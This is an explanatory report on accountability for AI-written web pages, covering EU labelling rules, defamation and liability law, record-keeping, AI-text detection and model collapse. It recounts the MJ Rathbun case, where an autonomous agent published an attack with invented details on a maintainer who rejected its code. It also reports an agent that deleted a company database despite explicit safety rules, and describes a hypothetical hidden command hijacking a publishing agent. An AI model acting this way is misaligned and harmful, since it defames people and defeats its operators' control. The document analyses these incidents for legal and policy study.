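The exception for reviewed text is better justified. If an editor has checked the facts and a publisher accepts legal responsibility for an article, most readers care less about how it was drafted. Giving it the same label as an unreviewed article would hide a useful difference, and could discourage newspapers from using AI even for work that their editors check closely.

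Critics can answer that readers cannot see whether the review took place. Since the code requires no record of individual reviews, a publisher may be able to show only that it has a procedure, not that anyone followed it for a certain article. Claiming the exception does require someone to accept responsibility publicly, which should deter an established newspaper from making false claims, but not an anonymous site with an invented editor. A short log entry for each article, giving the reviewer and the time, would help to settle disputes, although, like the "approve" button, it wouldn't show how carefully anyone had read the text.

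Garina objects that too many key concepts, such as where ordinary editing ends, depend on case-by-case judgement. Marking methods also have no common benchmarks, so companies will at first test their own methods. The Commission can reasonably reply that the technology is changing too quickly for fixed standards, and the AI Office must review the code at least every two years. In the meantime, two companies could both conclude they comply while using watermarks of very different strength.

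The law firm Slaughter and May asks who is liable under the act once somebody has removed a mark and spread the content. Its example is a deepfake, but text raises the same problem. Suppose a professional site labels an article written by an AI agent, and a second agent rewords it and posts it on a hobbyist's page. The first site has met its duty to label, the hobbyist is exempt from labelling, and the host isn't a deployer. The provider of the second agent should have marked the new wording, but if the agent runs at home on a model that doesn't mark its output, that provider may be hard to identify.

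Some critics worry that the marks could disclose too much. WITNESS (2026) argued that the code's second draft lacked privacy safeguards for signed metadata, the most widely applicable method, and that general data protection law wouldn't fill the gap because people disagree about which metadata is personal. The final code partly addresses this by encouraging companies to add further details only "without including privacy-sensitive or business-sensitive information", and by requiring compliance with data protection law where such details are strictly necessary or a user asks for them. Companies still have to decide which details are sensitive.

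## Accountability when an agent's page causes harm

A label that meets the EU's disclosure duties tells readers that an AI wrote a page. Someone harmed by the page also needs to find out who is responsible, get an explanation of what happened, and get a remedy, such as a correction, the page's removal or money. Accountability means being able to do all three, and being able to do one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a host can delete a false article without anyone learning who ran the agent, and a reader who knows who ran it may never get a reply.

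### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026, a GitHub account named MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free, widely used charting program. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, recognised the account as an AI agent and rejected the code. The project requires every contribution to be vouched for by a person who understands the changes. It had also reserved this task for newcomers, and Shambaugh had spent longer describing the task than he would have needed to fix the code himself.

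According to Willison, the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written about the maintainer. The post, about 1,100 words long and titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story", blamed the rejection on prejudice and insecurity. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh wrote that the agent had searched the web for personal information and presented invented details as fact.

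The post did some damage. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then covered the dispute in an article that included quotations an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and admitted the error, and the reporter apologised. Shambaugh considers this an example of accountability working, because readers knew whom to blame and the publisher had a reputation to protect. The agent also published an apology, but its original attack stayed online and nobody knew who ran the account.

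With help from a reader, Shambaugh downloaded the account's public activity on GitHub. The Shamblog reports that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack eight hours into that stretch. This is good evidence that software was running the account, but it doesn't show whether a person messaged the software during those eight hours.

The operator came forward anonymously six days after the post and called the project a social experiment. In the statement, which The Shamblog published, the operator described an OpenClaw agent that had its own accounts and ran on an isolated virtual machine. Its job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about the work. The operator usually sent it only a few words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything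 the agent did.

The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After the agent reported the angry reactions, the operator told it to "act more professional" but did not explain why they let it keep running for the rest of the six days. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down, and the account's activity on GitHub stopped.

### What rests on the operator's word

Some of this story is on public record, and some comes only from a person with an obvious interest in telling it favourably:

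| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The account offered the code, published the attack and later apologised | Public posts |
| Software was running the account at the time | The timing of its public activity |
| The person who came forward controlled the blog | They uploaded a statement to it |
| The agent used models from several companies | The operator's word |
| Nobody ordered or read the attack before it appeared | The operator's word, with some indirect support |
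| The agent's instructions were fairly mild | Matching copies from the operator and the agent |

The operator could have supplied both copies of the instructions, which weakens them as evidence. The agent's copy also lacks the last several lines. The instructions call the agent a "scientific programming God" and tell it not to stand down when it is right, but they also tell it not to be offensive or leak private information. The agent could edit the instructions file, and the operator did not know when some of the more combative lines had appeared. A dated history of the file might have shown whether the operator or the agent wrote them.

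Even the operator's denial is unclear, because one line reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". The operator presumably left out a "not". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also describes this account as a claim.

Shambaugh's personal estimate was a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it or prompted it in an ordinary chat session. The agent researched and wrote two long posts faster than a person could have, which is strong evidence against a human writer. But it would have worked just as fast if the operator had typed "write something about this", and the evidence that nobody gave such an order is much weaker. For example, the agent attacked nobody else and later apologised, which would be odd behaviour for a troll.

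### What a label, watermark or identifier would have added

Shambaugh would have learned nothing from a disclosure label, since he had rejected the agent's code because it came from an AI. A label might have helped people who followed a link to the post, but the agent's complaints there about discrimination against AI agents already hinted that an AI had written it. A note that no human had checked the facts would have been more useful to them.

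Shambaugh could at best have learned from a watermark which company to ask for records, and few companies watermarked their text in February 2026. The company would also have had records of only its own part of the agent's activity.

An agent identifier could have helped most with finding the operator. A signature connecting the account, the blog and the code would have added little, because they were already linked by name. If a trusted body had held the operator's identity in escrow, it could have forwarded Shambaugh's complaint on the first day, though the operator might still have ignored it. A delegation credential could have recorded that the agent had permission to blog, but probably not whether it was allowed to criticise people.

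Outsiders can sometimes identify an operator who has not come forward, as they did when they traced pages that OpenAI's agents had written on outside websites in 2026 to the company. Otherwise, an American claimant can sue an unnamed defendant and ask the court to order a host to hand over account details. Those details may be only an email address and a network address, in which case the claimant needs another order against another company. Courts also protect anonymous speakers at this stage. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's Supreme Court required a claimant to produce substantial evidence of defamation before learning a blogger's name. These rules prevent claimants from using weak lawsuits to unmask critics, but they also make it expensive to find a careless operator.

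### Defamation when nobody read the text

Defamation law lets people sue over false statements that damage their reputation. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists the elements in Delaware: the statement must be defamatory, refer to the claimant, be published to somebody else who understands it as defamatory, and cause injury. Shambaugh would have some difficulty proving the first element, because American law generally protects opinions that don't imply false facts. A court would have to separate the invented details from the remarks about insecurity.

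Suppose the parking article falsely reports that the owner of a private car park bribed a councillor. That would defame both of them, and the site would have published it to the whole town. It is harder to decide whether the hobbyist was at fault.

The councillor is a public official, so US constitutional law requires proof of actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The hobbyist hadn't read the article, so couldn't have known it was false. The councillor could argue that publishing unread AI text about named people is reckless in itself, but in *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), the Supreme Court required evidence that the defendant actually had serious doubts about whether the statement was true. A hobbyist who reads nothing may therefore be safer from this claim than one who reads the draft, has doubts and publishes it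 anyway.

The car park's owner is probably a private person, who in most US states has to prove only negligence (a failure to take reasonable care). Nobody read this serious accusation before it appeared, which would be strong evidence that the hobbyist was negligent.

A complaint changes both cases. If the owner writes to the hobbyist on Wednesday and the agent repeats the accusation on Friday, the hobbyist will find it harder to plead ignorance. Adams notes that courts have also treated a refusal to retract as possible evidence of actual malice. Operators therefore need to read complaints about their agent's articles, even if they don't read the articles themselves.

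### The cases so far

The leading AI defamation cases concern answers from chatbots and search engines, not pages that an agent published on its own site. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) describes the facts of *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, ChatGPT suggested to someone researching a lawsuit that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun rights group. A Georgia judge let Walters's claim proceed in January 2024, but OpenAI won in May 2025 after both sides had gathered evidence.

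According to Adams, that judge found that a reasonable reader in those circumstances wouldn't have believed the answer, and that OpenAI had warned users about accuracy. Walters also had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known this answer would probably be false. The first reason would help the hobbyist less, because readers of the parking article would see ChatGPT's warnings only if the hobbyist's site displayed them.

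The other cases are still open:

- *Wolf River Electric v. Google*: A Minnesota solar company alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) considers this claim stronger than earlier ones, because the company appears to be a private claimant with evidence of specific losses, including a $150,000 contract. A federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's courts in January 2026.
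- *Starbuck v. Google*: The activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's chatbots invented accusations of sexual assault and other crimes. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the claim. Starbuck had written to Google's lawyers before the 22 statements in the lawsuit appeared, and the judge held that this could help to prove actual malice.
- *Keene v. Google*: James Keene, an author, says AI Overviews described him as a murderer serving a life sentence. A judge let part of the claim proceed in September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the amended complaint of 14 October relies mainly on Keene's repeated warnings to Google, and alleges new false statements as recently as late September.

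*Starbuck* also shows how little a claimant has to prove at the start of a case. The judge provisionally accepted a chatbot's statement that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 people. Delaware's rules required the court only to assume that this was possible, without deciding whether a chatbot can reliably count its users, so the ruling is no reason to trust an agent's explanation of its own behaviour.

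Two companies sued Google in Munich over an AI Overview that linked them to fraud. Google argued that users could check the sources. Connor reported that the court rejected this argument, treated the overview as a statement in its own right and ordered Google to stop repeating the claims. The judgment isn't final. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, the overview organised material in a way that no single source did, and a similar answer appeared after the companies sent Google a formal warning.

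In all these cases, the defendant both made the model and presented its words to the public. In the hobbyist's case, the developer only returns text through an API, and the hobbyist publishes it. The developer may not know that the parking article exists and can't remove it. The Google cases are therefore a better guide to the hobbyist's liability than to the developer's. The importance of warnings in *Starbuck* and *Keene* suggests that a developer would be easier to sue once somebody had told it about a recurring falsehood.

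### Negligence and agency law

The driver fined at the station can't sue for defamation, because the wrong answer didn't damage anyone's reputation. The driver would have to show that the hobbyist owed readers a duty of care and caused the fine by breaching it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* sets out the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care.

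American courts have been reluctant to apply such rules to published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on a book about wild mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that its publisher had no duty to check the facts. By contrast, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal made the airline compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The hobbyist's agent answered one reader's direct question, as the airline's chatbot did, but the reader wasn't a customer, so a court could reasonably decide the driver's claim either way.

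Agency law is less helpful here than its name suggests. It covers people who agree to act for somebody else, called the principal. An employer, for example, usually has to pay for harm that an employee causes while doing the job, even if the employer was careful. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent.

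Treating the agent as a tool makes it hard for the hobbyist to blame it, but doesn't make the hobbyist automatically liable, because the driver would still need to prove that the hobbyist was careless. Courts could remove that requirement by extending to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' mistakes. That rule may already matter if the hobbyist runs the site as an employee of a residents' association, because the association could then be liable for the hobbyist's own mistakes.

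Delaware may eventually give harmed readers another party to sue, the autonomous firm itself. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan that officials announced in July for a new kind of company, the AIC, which would give legal personality to firms that run autonomously. If the firm's owners had the usual limited liability, a reader who sued it could recover only what the firm owned.

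### Hosts and Section 230

In the United States, a page's host is often the easiest party to find but the hardest to sue, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of someone else's content. In a case before the Delaware Superior Court, Apple and other companies argued that they met the three conditions for this protection: they provided an interactive computer service, the claim treated them as publishers, and a third party had created the content.

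The comment service would probably meet the same conditions for the reply about the station car park, because the hobbyist's agent wrote the reply and the service only displayed it. The statute requires another "person or entity" to be responsible for the content. An agent is neither, but the hobbyist who set it running is probably the responsible person. Section 230 protects the service even if it receives a complaint and leaves the reply online, but in the EU a host can become liable if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly.

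A host can still remove a page voluntarily, which gives the harmed person a remedy without a lawsuit but can also destroy evidence. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that a public record would remain.

Developers are in a weaker position because their models produce the words. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Google didn't include Section 230 among its three arguments for dismissal in *Starbuck*, though that choice doesn't settle the law. A platform that runs its own agents would have the same problem. Moltbook's position would be less clear, since its instructions suggested subjects and even phrases to other people's agents. A general suggestion to share something helpful probably wouldn't make Moltbook responsible for an invented accusation.

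Section 230 also protects users who pass on other people's content. If a second agent copied the false story about the bribe word for word, its operator might be immune even though the first operator was not. If the second agent reworded the story, its operator would have more trouble arguing that the content came entirely from someone else.

### Blaming the agent

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, bars defendants from arguing in their defence that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm". According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, this applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI system that allegedly caused the harm.

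Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The act creates no new right to compensation, and the defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or another person's share of the fault. The hobbyist couldn't defeat the driver's claim by saying that the agent wrote the answer by itself, but could argue that an intruder had altered it. The act also probably doesn't help the councillor prove actual malice, because a hobbyist who says "I never read it" is disputing something the councillor has to prove in any case, not blaming the AI.

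Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, took a similar position on 25 September 2026. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, quotes his promise to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson argued that when a tool does what somebody told it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He said that when companies had reported a system escaping human control, the audit trails later showed it following instructions.

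In some incidents, the operator didn't order the harm but left the agent able to cause it. Brinsa recounts how a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the main database in April 2026 despite explicit safety rules, using a password-like token it had found. If MJ Rathbun's operator was telling the truth, the attack on Shambaugh happened in much the same way, since the operator didn't order it but did give the agent a blog and permission to publish without asking.

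Ferguson's remarks are a view about enforcement, not a rule of law, and they are less hard on developers than they sound. In 2024, he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that a provider should be liable only if it knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law with its product. On that view, the company whose model wrote the attack on Shambaugh would probably not be liable. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan also reports law professor Paul Ohm's warning that American hacking laws are badly suited to agents because they require intentional access. The actual malice standard causes a similar problem in defamation, because a court that refuses to blame the tool can still find that no person had the required state of mind.

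### Should the operator always answer?

A simpler rule would make operators answer for everything their agents publish. The case for it has four steps:

1. The operator decides to run the agent, chooses what it can do and can stop it.
2. Whoever controls a risky activity for their own purposes should answer for the harm it causes.
3. A person harmed by a page can't be expected to work out which of several parties was at fault.
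4. So the operator should always answer, and can then seek a contribution from anyone else who was to blame.

The argument works well against a careless operator. MJ Rathbun's operator chose the instructions, told the agent not to ask before responding and let it continue after the complaints. A comment from the agent's own account disputed this, asking what an operator can do "beyond adding a system prompt note". An operator can also withdraw the agent's permission to publish, hold its posts for approval, delete a post or switch the agent off. None of these steps requires understanding why the model wrote what it did.

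Responsibility is harder to assign when an agent is hijacked. Suppose someone hides a command in the council's announcement, and the agent obeys it and accuses the car park's owner of bribery. The hobbyist still controls the website but didn't control the agent's decision, so the first premise is only partly true. But hidden commands are a well-known danger, and a court might find the hobbyist careless for letting the agent publish whatever it wrote after reading outside pages. It would be less likely to blame a hobbyist who had restricted the agent sensibly and lost control through an unknown flaw. The attacker is most at fault in either case, but may be impossible to find.

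The third test is a defect in the developer's model. If an unannounced update makes a reliable model start inventing criminal convictions, the developer caused the problem and is the only party that can repair it for everyone. The second premise applies to the developer too, because the developer controls a risky activity and profits from it. The hobbyist could have caught an invented conviction by reading the article. It would be different if a fault in the agent software published drafts despite a working "approve" button, because careful review would not have prevented the harm.

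Product liability law, which can make manufacturers pay for defects without proof of carelessness, fills little of this gap. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a damaged reputation or a parking fine.

The third premise also has a practical weakness. Shambaugh could easily identify the host, but the operator stayed hidden for six days and never gave a name. A strict rule would give a harmed person a strong claim against the party they are least likely to find, and an operator who is a hobbyist may be unable to pay. Mandatory identification could make operators easier to find, but it would limit anonymous speech.

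The operator should always have to receive complaints, explain what the agent did as far as the records allow, and correct or remove a false page, even when an intruder or a developer caused the harm. Only the operator can do all of this, and it takes little work. Compensation should depend more on fault, with a heavier burden on operators who let agents accuse named people without review. If the operator has to show that it took reasonable precautions, the harmed person doesn't have to reconstruct what happened on someone else's server.

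### The records each party would need

All of this depends on evidence. Zweifel-Keegan expects the FTC's position to require companies to keep unalterable logs that show who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits were enforced. For a published page, useful records would include these:

| Party | What to keep | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Every version of the instructions, with the source of each change | Whether a person or the agent wrote a harmful rule |
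| Operator | Messages to the agent, pages it read, tool calls and approvals | Whether somebody ordered the text, hijacked the agent or reviewed the draft |
| Developer | Account, session, time, exact model version and output | Which model produced the text, and whether an update changed its behaviour |
| Host | Logins, every version of the page, complaints and responses | Which account posted, and how quickly anyone acted on a complaint |

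The operator's log should be stored where the agent can't change it. At PocketOS, the backups disappeared along with the database because the company had stored them too close together. An operator who has sole control of a log can also easily edit it before showing it to anyone. The hobbyist could make later edits detectable by sending a hash of each day's log to an independent archive, which would keep the contents private.

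The agent's software could connect the logs by attaching a random reference number to each request to the model and storing that number with the finished page. An investigator could then match the page to one entry in the developer's records instead of searching by time and wording. This would be especially useful where someone spreads an agent's work across several companies, as MJ Rathbun's operator claimed to have done.

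Developers also need to keep the records long enough. California generally gives people a year to sue for libel, so a log deleted after 30 days will often be gone before a lawyer asks for it. But keeping every conversation for a year would expose a lot of private information about people who have harmed nobody. A developer could delete the text early and keep only its hash, the model version and the account reference. A matching hash would confirm that a session produced an exact copy of the parking article, but the hashes wouldn't match if the agent had changed even a comma before publishing it.

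## Machine-written text in training data: how much there is and whether it degrades models

On Tuesday night a crawler copies the parking article without the hobbyist's logs, and a year later a developer may train a new model on the copy. One article makes no difference to a model trained on trillions of words, but AI-written pages together might if they make up enough of what crawlers collect. Some researchers expect models trained on such text to lose variety and accuracy with each generation. Others think this fear comes from experiments that don't resemble how developers train models.

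### How classifiers recognise AI text

Most pages have no disclosure label, and testing for a watermark requires a key from the developer. To count AI-written pages, researchers therefore use classifiers, programs that look for typical AI writing. Pangram, a company that sells one, trains a language model on texts known to be human-written or AI-written, then uses it to score new texts. Binoculars, a free alternative, needs no labelled examples. It measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, since models tend to write more predictably than people do.

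Both methods make mistakes. Binoculars can flag famous human texts because language models have nearly memorized them. For this reason, *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and colleagues, 2026), a study of whole websites, misclassified a site that hosts the Bible. Even rare mistakes add up when most text is human-written. Suppose 500 out of 10,000 sites are AI-written. A detector that catches all 500 but also flags 1% of the human-written sites produces 95 false alarms, so about one in six flagged sites is human-written.

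Detectors can also mistake newer models' text for human writing. The method in *DeGenTWeb*, which relies on Binoculars, missed all the test sites from several 2026 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's commercial detector correctly classified all 1,320 pages in a smaller test of recent AI posts and old human pages. But checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars.

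Researchers who know both error rates can correct for them. The simplest formula is:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

If a detector flags 20% of pages, catches 72% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human-written ones, the true AI-written share is (20 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 23%. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) use a more elaborate version of this calculation in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, with error rates that vary by a page's language, length and type of site.

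Such corrections work for large samples but can't show who wrote a particular text. Visokay and colleagues mention the Caine Prize for African Writing, which put its winning story under review in October 2026 after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The story's author denies using AI.

### How much of the web is AI-written

Most estimates use pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that saves a snapshot of the public web about once a month. Its archive supplies much of the text used to train models. Visokay and colleagues sampled pages from it in every language. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, sampled English pages. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on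 the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) instead used newly published sites from the Internet Archive.

| Study | Sample | Detector | False-positive rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 5.1 million pages in all languages, January 2019 to August 2026 | Open Pangram, plus Binoculars for English | 4.5% on English-only pages and 28.5% on bilingual ones (Open Pangram, before correction) | About 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages in August 2026 |
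| Bestvater and colleagues | 10,000 English pages from July 2026 | Open Pangram | About 1% | 10% of all pages; 35% of dated pages published since ChatGPT's release |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English-language sites, August 2022 to May 2025 | Pangram v3 | Near zero, judging by pages from before ChatGPT | About 35% of new sites by mid-2025 |
| Graphite | 55,400 English articles published from January 2020 to March 2026 | Average of Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero | 1.4% to 1.8% | About 50% of new articles since early 2025 |
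| He, Govindan and colleagues | 117,069 English-language sites, January 2020 to July 2026 | Binoculars, on 15 pages per site | 0.12% of sites | 20.9% of the newest sites, from 2026, are mostly AI-written |

Much of the difference between estimates comes from what each study counts. In the Pew sample, the estimate is 10% when old pages are included and 35% when they are not. The 35% figure covers only pages with a publication date in their code, which Pew Research Center says 10% to 15% of pages have.

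Graphite's figure is even higher because it covers only articles, which are what people ask a model to write, and leaves out pages such as shop and contact pages. *DeGenTWeb* counts sites, so a blog with 15 pages has the same weight as a newspaper with a million, and a site with a few AI articles doesn't count. By contrast, Ahrefs' *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (2025) counts a page if it contains any AI text. Ahrefs, a marketing software company, built the detector used in the study.

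Estimates also depend on the detector. Graphite's earlier study used only one, and its estimates were about three percentage points higher. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) reports that this detector had a false-positive rate of 4.2%.

The gap between Pew's 10% and the 32.8% that Visokay and colleagues report is harder to explain, because both figures describe English pages from Common Crawl, a month apart, and depend mainly on the same detector. Visokay and colleagues correct for AI pages that the detector misses, but a similar correction would raise Pew's figure only to about 13%. They also drop pages with less than 500 characters of main text, and remove menus and footers before running the detector. Pew ran the detector on all the text in the body of the page, so human-written menus may have hidden some of the AI writing. Pew also used a different threshold for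 flagging a page. These differences probably explain much of the gap, but confirming that would require running both methods on the same pages.

The studies also report different trends. Graphite found that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share of all pages has risen faster since January 2025, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 in the two years before. These findings can both be true, because even if the AI share of new articles stays at half, the share of all pages will keep rising as old human-written pages make up less of the total. In *DeGenTWeb* the AI share of new sites fell from 25.0% in the first half of 2025, but that may only be because Binoculars can't detect text from the latest models.

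AI seems to have written or heavily edited about a quarter of the longer pages in a 2026 crawl, and between a third and a half of new English ones.

None of these figures measures how much agents post themselves. A classifier examines only the words, so the parking article would get the same score if the hobbyist had pasted it in from a chat window. Most of what agents write on forums is missing from the samples, because classifiers are unreliable on very short texts and Common Crawl can't reach many social platforms. The agent's one-sentence reply wouldn't appear in any of them as a separate text.

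He, Govindan and colleagues found 18 sites that shared one advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts between them. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. Somebody almost certainly automated the posting, but they could have used an agent or a much simpler script.

### From the crawl to the training set

Developers train on only part of a crawl. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model, describes web text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots taken between 2013 and late 2024. Simple rules that look for faults like missing punctuation or endless repetition removed 76% of it, and a filter for English removed another 2.5%. AI articles seldom have such faults, so the AI share of a training set could be higher or lower than the crawl's.

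Training-data filters can miss even obvious nonsense. Some website owners trap crawlers in a maze of meaningless pages using Nepenthes, a program that generates text without a language model. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that one of these pages ended up in FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl. The page includes a phrase about something that "was largely outside of the population of Las Vegas", but FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. When the researchers rebuilt FineWeb's filters and ran them on the archived maze pages, 3.0% got through. A fluent article with a wrong parking charge would be much harder for these filters to catch.

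### How a model loses rare cases

Shumailov and colleagues made the term "model collapse" widely known with a 2024 article in *Nature* about how models degrade when each trains on the output of the one before. In early collapse, models lose information about rare cases. In late collapse, they blur different kinds of text together and their output becomes less varied, until it has little in common with the original data.

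Rare cases disappear first because a sample can easily miss them. Suppose one in every 1,000 human-written articles about parking mentions an exemption for carers, and a first model learns to mention it at the same rate. If a second model trains on 1,000 articles from the first, there is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) that none of them mentions the exemption. The second model then can't learn about it, and neither can any later model that trains only on the second one's output.

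The loss of variety is easiest to follow with numbers instead of text. Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, which has a mean and a variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Each generation goes like this:

1. Draw n numbers at random from the current curve.
2. Fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes those numbers most probable. Its mean is the average of the sample, and its variance is the average squared distance from that average.
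3. Throw the numbers away and start again from the new curve.

The new variance is slightly too small on average, because the sample's average lies closer to the sampled numbers than the true mean does. If x stands for each number, m for the sample's average, μ for the true mean and σ² for the true variance, then:

Σ(x − m)² = Σ(x − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is nσ² and the second is σ², which leaves (n − 1)σ². Dividing by n gives the new curve's expected variance, which is (n − 1)/n times the old variance. With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the expected variance, so about 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) is left after 100 generations. With n = 1,000, about 90% would be left after the same number of generations.

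Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n, which removes this bias. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) analyse that version in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*. The expected variance stays the same, but in nearly every run the variance still shrinks eventually, because a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves it 1% lower than it started. The mean also drifts further and further from the true value, and Schaeffer and colleagues show that this drift, not the loss of rare cases, makes the overall error grow without limit. However, *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) concludes that biased estimation, as in the maximum-likelihood version, speeds up collapse.

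Shumailov and colleagues also tested this with real text by training a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia articles and then training a series of models, each on the output of the one before. *Benchmarking Recursive-Collapse Warning Claims Under Matched False-Positive Control* (2026), which reanalyses their results, describes five runs of ten generations, with either none or 10% of the original data kept. The models clearly got worse, though they didn't become useless. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that the models' error on real text rose, fell back and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above that of the first model. Most of what later models wrote was more ordinary, but they occasionally produced passages that the first model would never have written.

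### Replacing old data or adding to it

In most of these experiments, new synthetic data replaces the old data in every generation. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens when developers instead add the new data to the old. They used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data, and each generation learned from the previous model's predictions plus fresh noise.

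If each batch of training data replaces the last, the errors add up in full, so the tenth model's error is ten times the first's. If the batches accumulate, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data and adds roughly a hundredth of the first model's error. The total error is then at most the first model's error multiplied by (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …). That sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, however many generations follow, even though the share of real data falls towards zero. In experiments with language and image models, errors also levelled off when data accumulated.

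Accumulation is much closer to what developers do. Older web text remains available after a model is trained, and Olmo 3's training text goes back to 2013. Schaeffer and colleagues add that the leading developers already hold large collections of human-written text from before AI writing became widespread.

Accumulation is also an imperfect description, because developers train on only a selection from the growing body of text. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the error appears to level off in this case too, though nobody had proved it. Some of the mathematical guarantees also require that the amount of AI text doesn't grow too fast. Old text can't help with new subjects either. If the agent's article is the only report of the council's vote, there is no human-written account to correct it.

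Accumulating data does not protect every kind of model either. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood fitting can avoid collapse when data accumulates, if the models meet certain mathematical conditions. The paper also constructs models that collapse severely even though data accumulates. Language models are far more complicated than the cases theorists can analyse, so it is hard to know which result applies to them.

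### The dispute over what counts as collapse

Some of the disagreement is about what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including a catastrophic rise in error, any rise in error, error that grows forever, shrinking variety, the loss of rare cases and the appearance of invented data.

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. In one experiment with an image generator, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that the model had avoided collapse, because the error hadn't kept rising.

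According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a 2024 proof of "strong" collapse shows that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' result that the error stays below a limit, because the error can stay below it without falling as data is added. It would still be a serious problem for a developer about to spend heavily on a larger training set.

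The speed of collapse matters as much as whether it happens. Schaeffer and colleagues consider a simple model in which each generation copies the frequencies of a fixed list of outcomes from a random sample. Eventually only one outcome is left, after an expected number of generations proportional to the sample size times the entropy (a measure of variety) of the original data. With the amount of text on the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse. This is a good argument against the most dramatic predictions, but the same arithmetic is much less reassuring about rare cases such as the carers' exemption, which had a 37% chance of disappearing in a single generation.

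Schaeffer and colleagues accept this. They predict that models trained on growing collections of real and synthetic data won't fail catastrophically but will lose some rare material, though they can't say how much or how quickly.

That loss is more worrying because AI text is more common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, which belong mostly to small businesses, local groups and individuals, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites. Information about one town's parking rules, for example, is likely to be on a little-linked site. Few other pages may cover the subject, so an AI-written page makes up more of what a model can learn about it.

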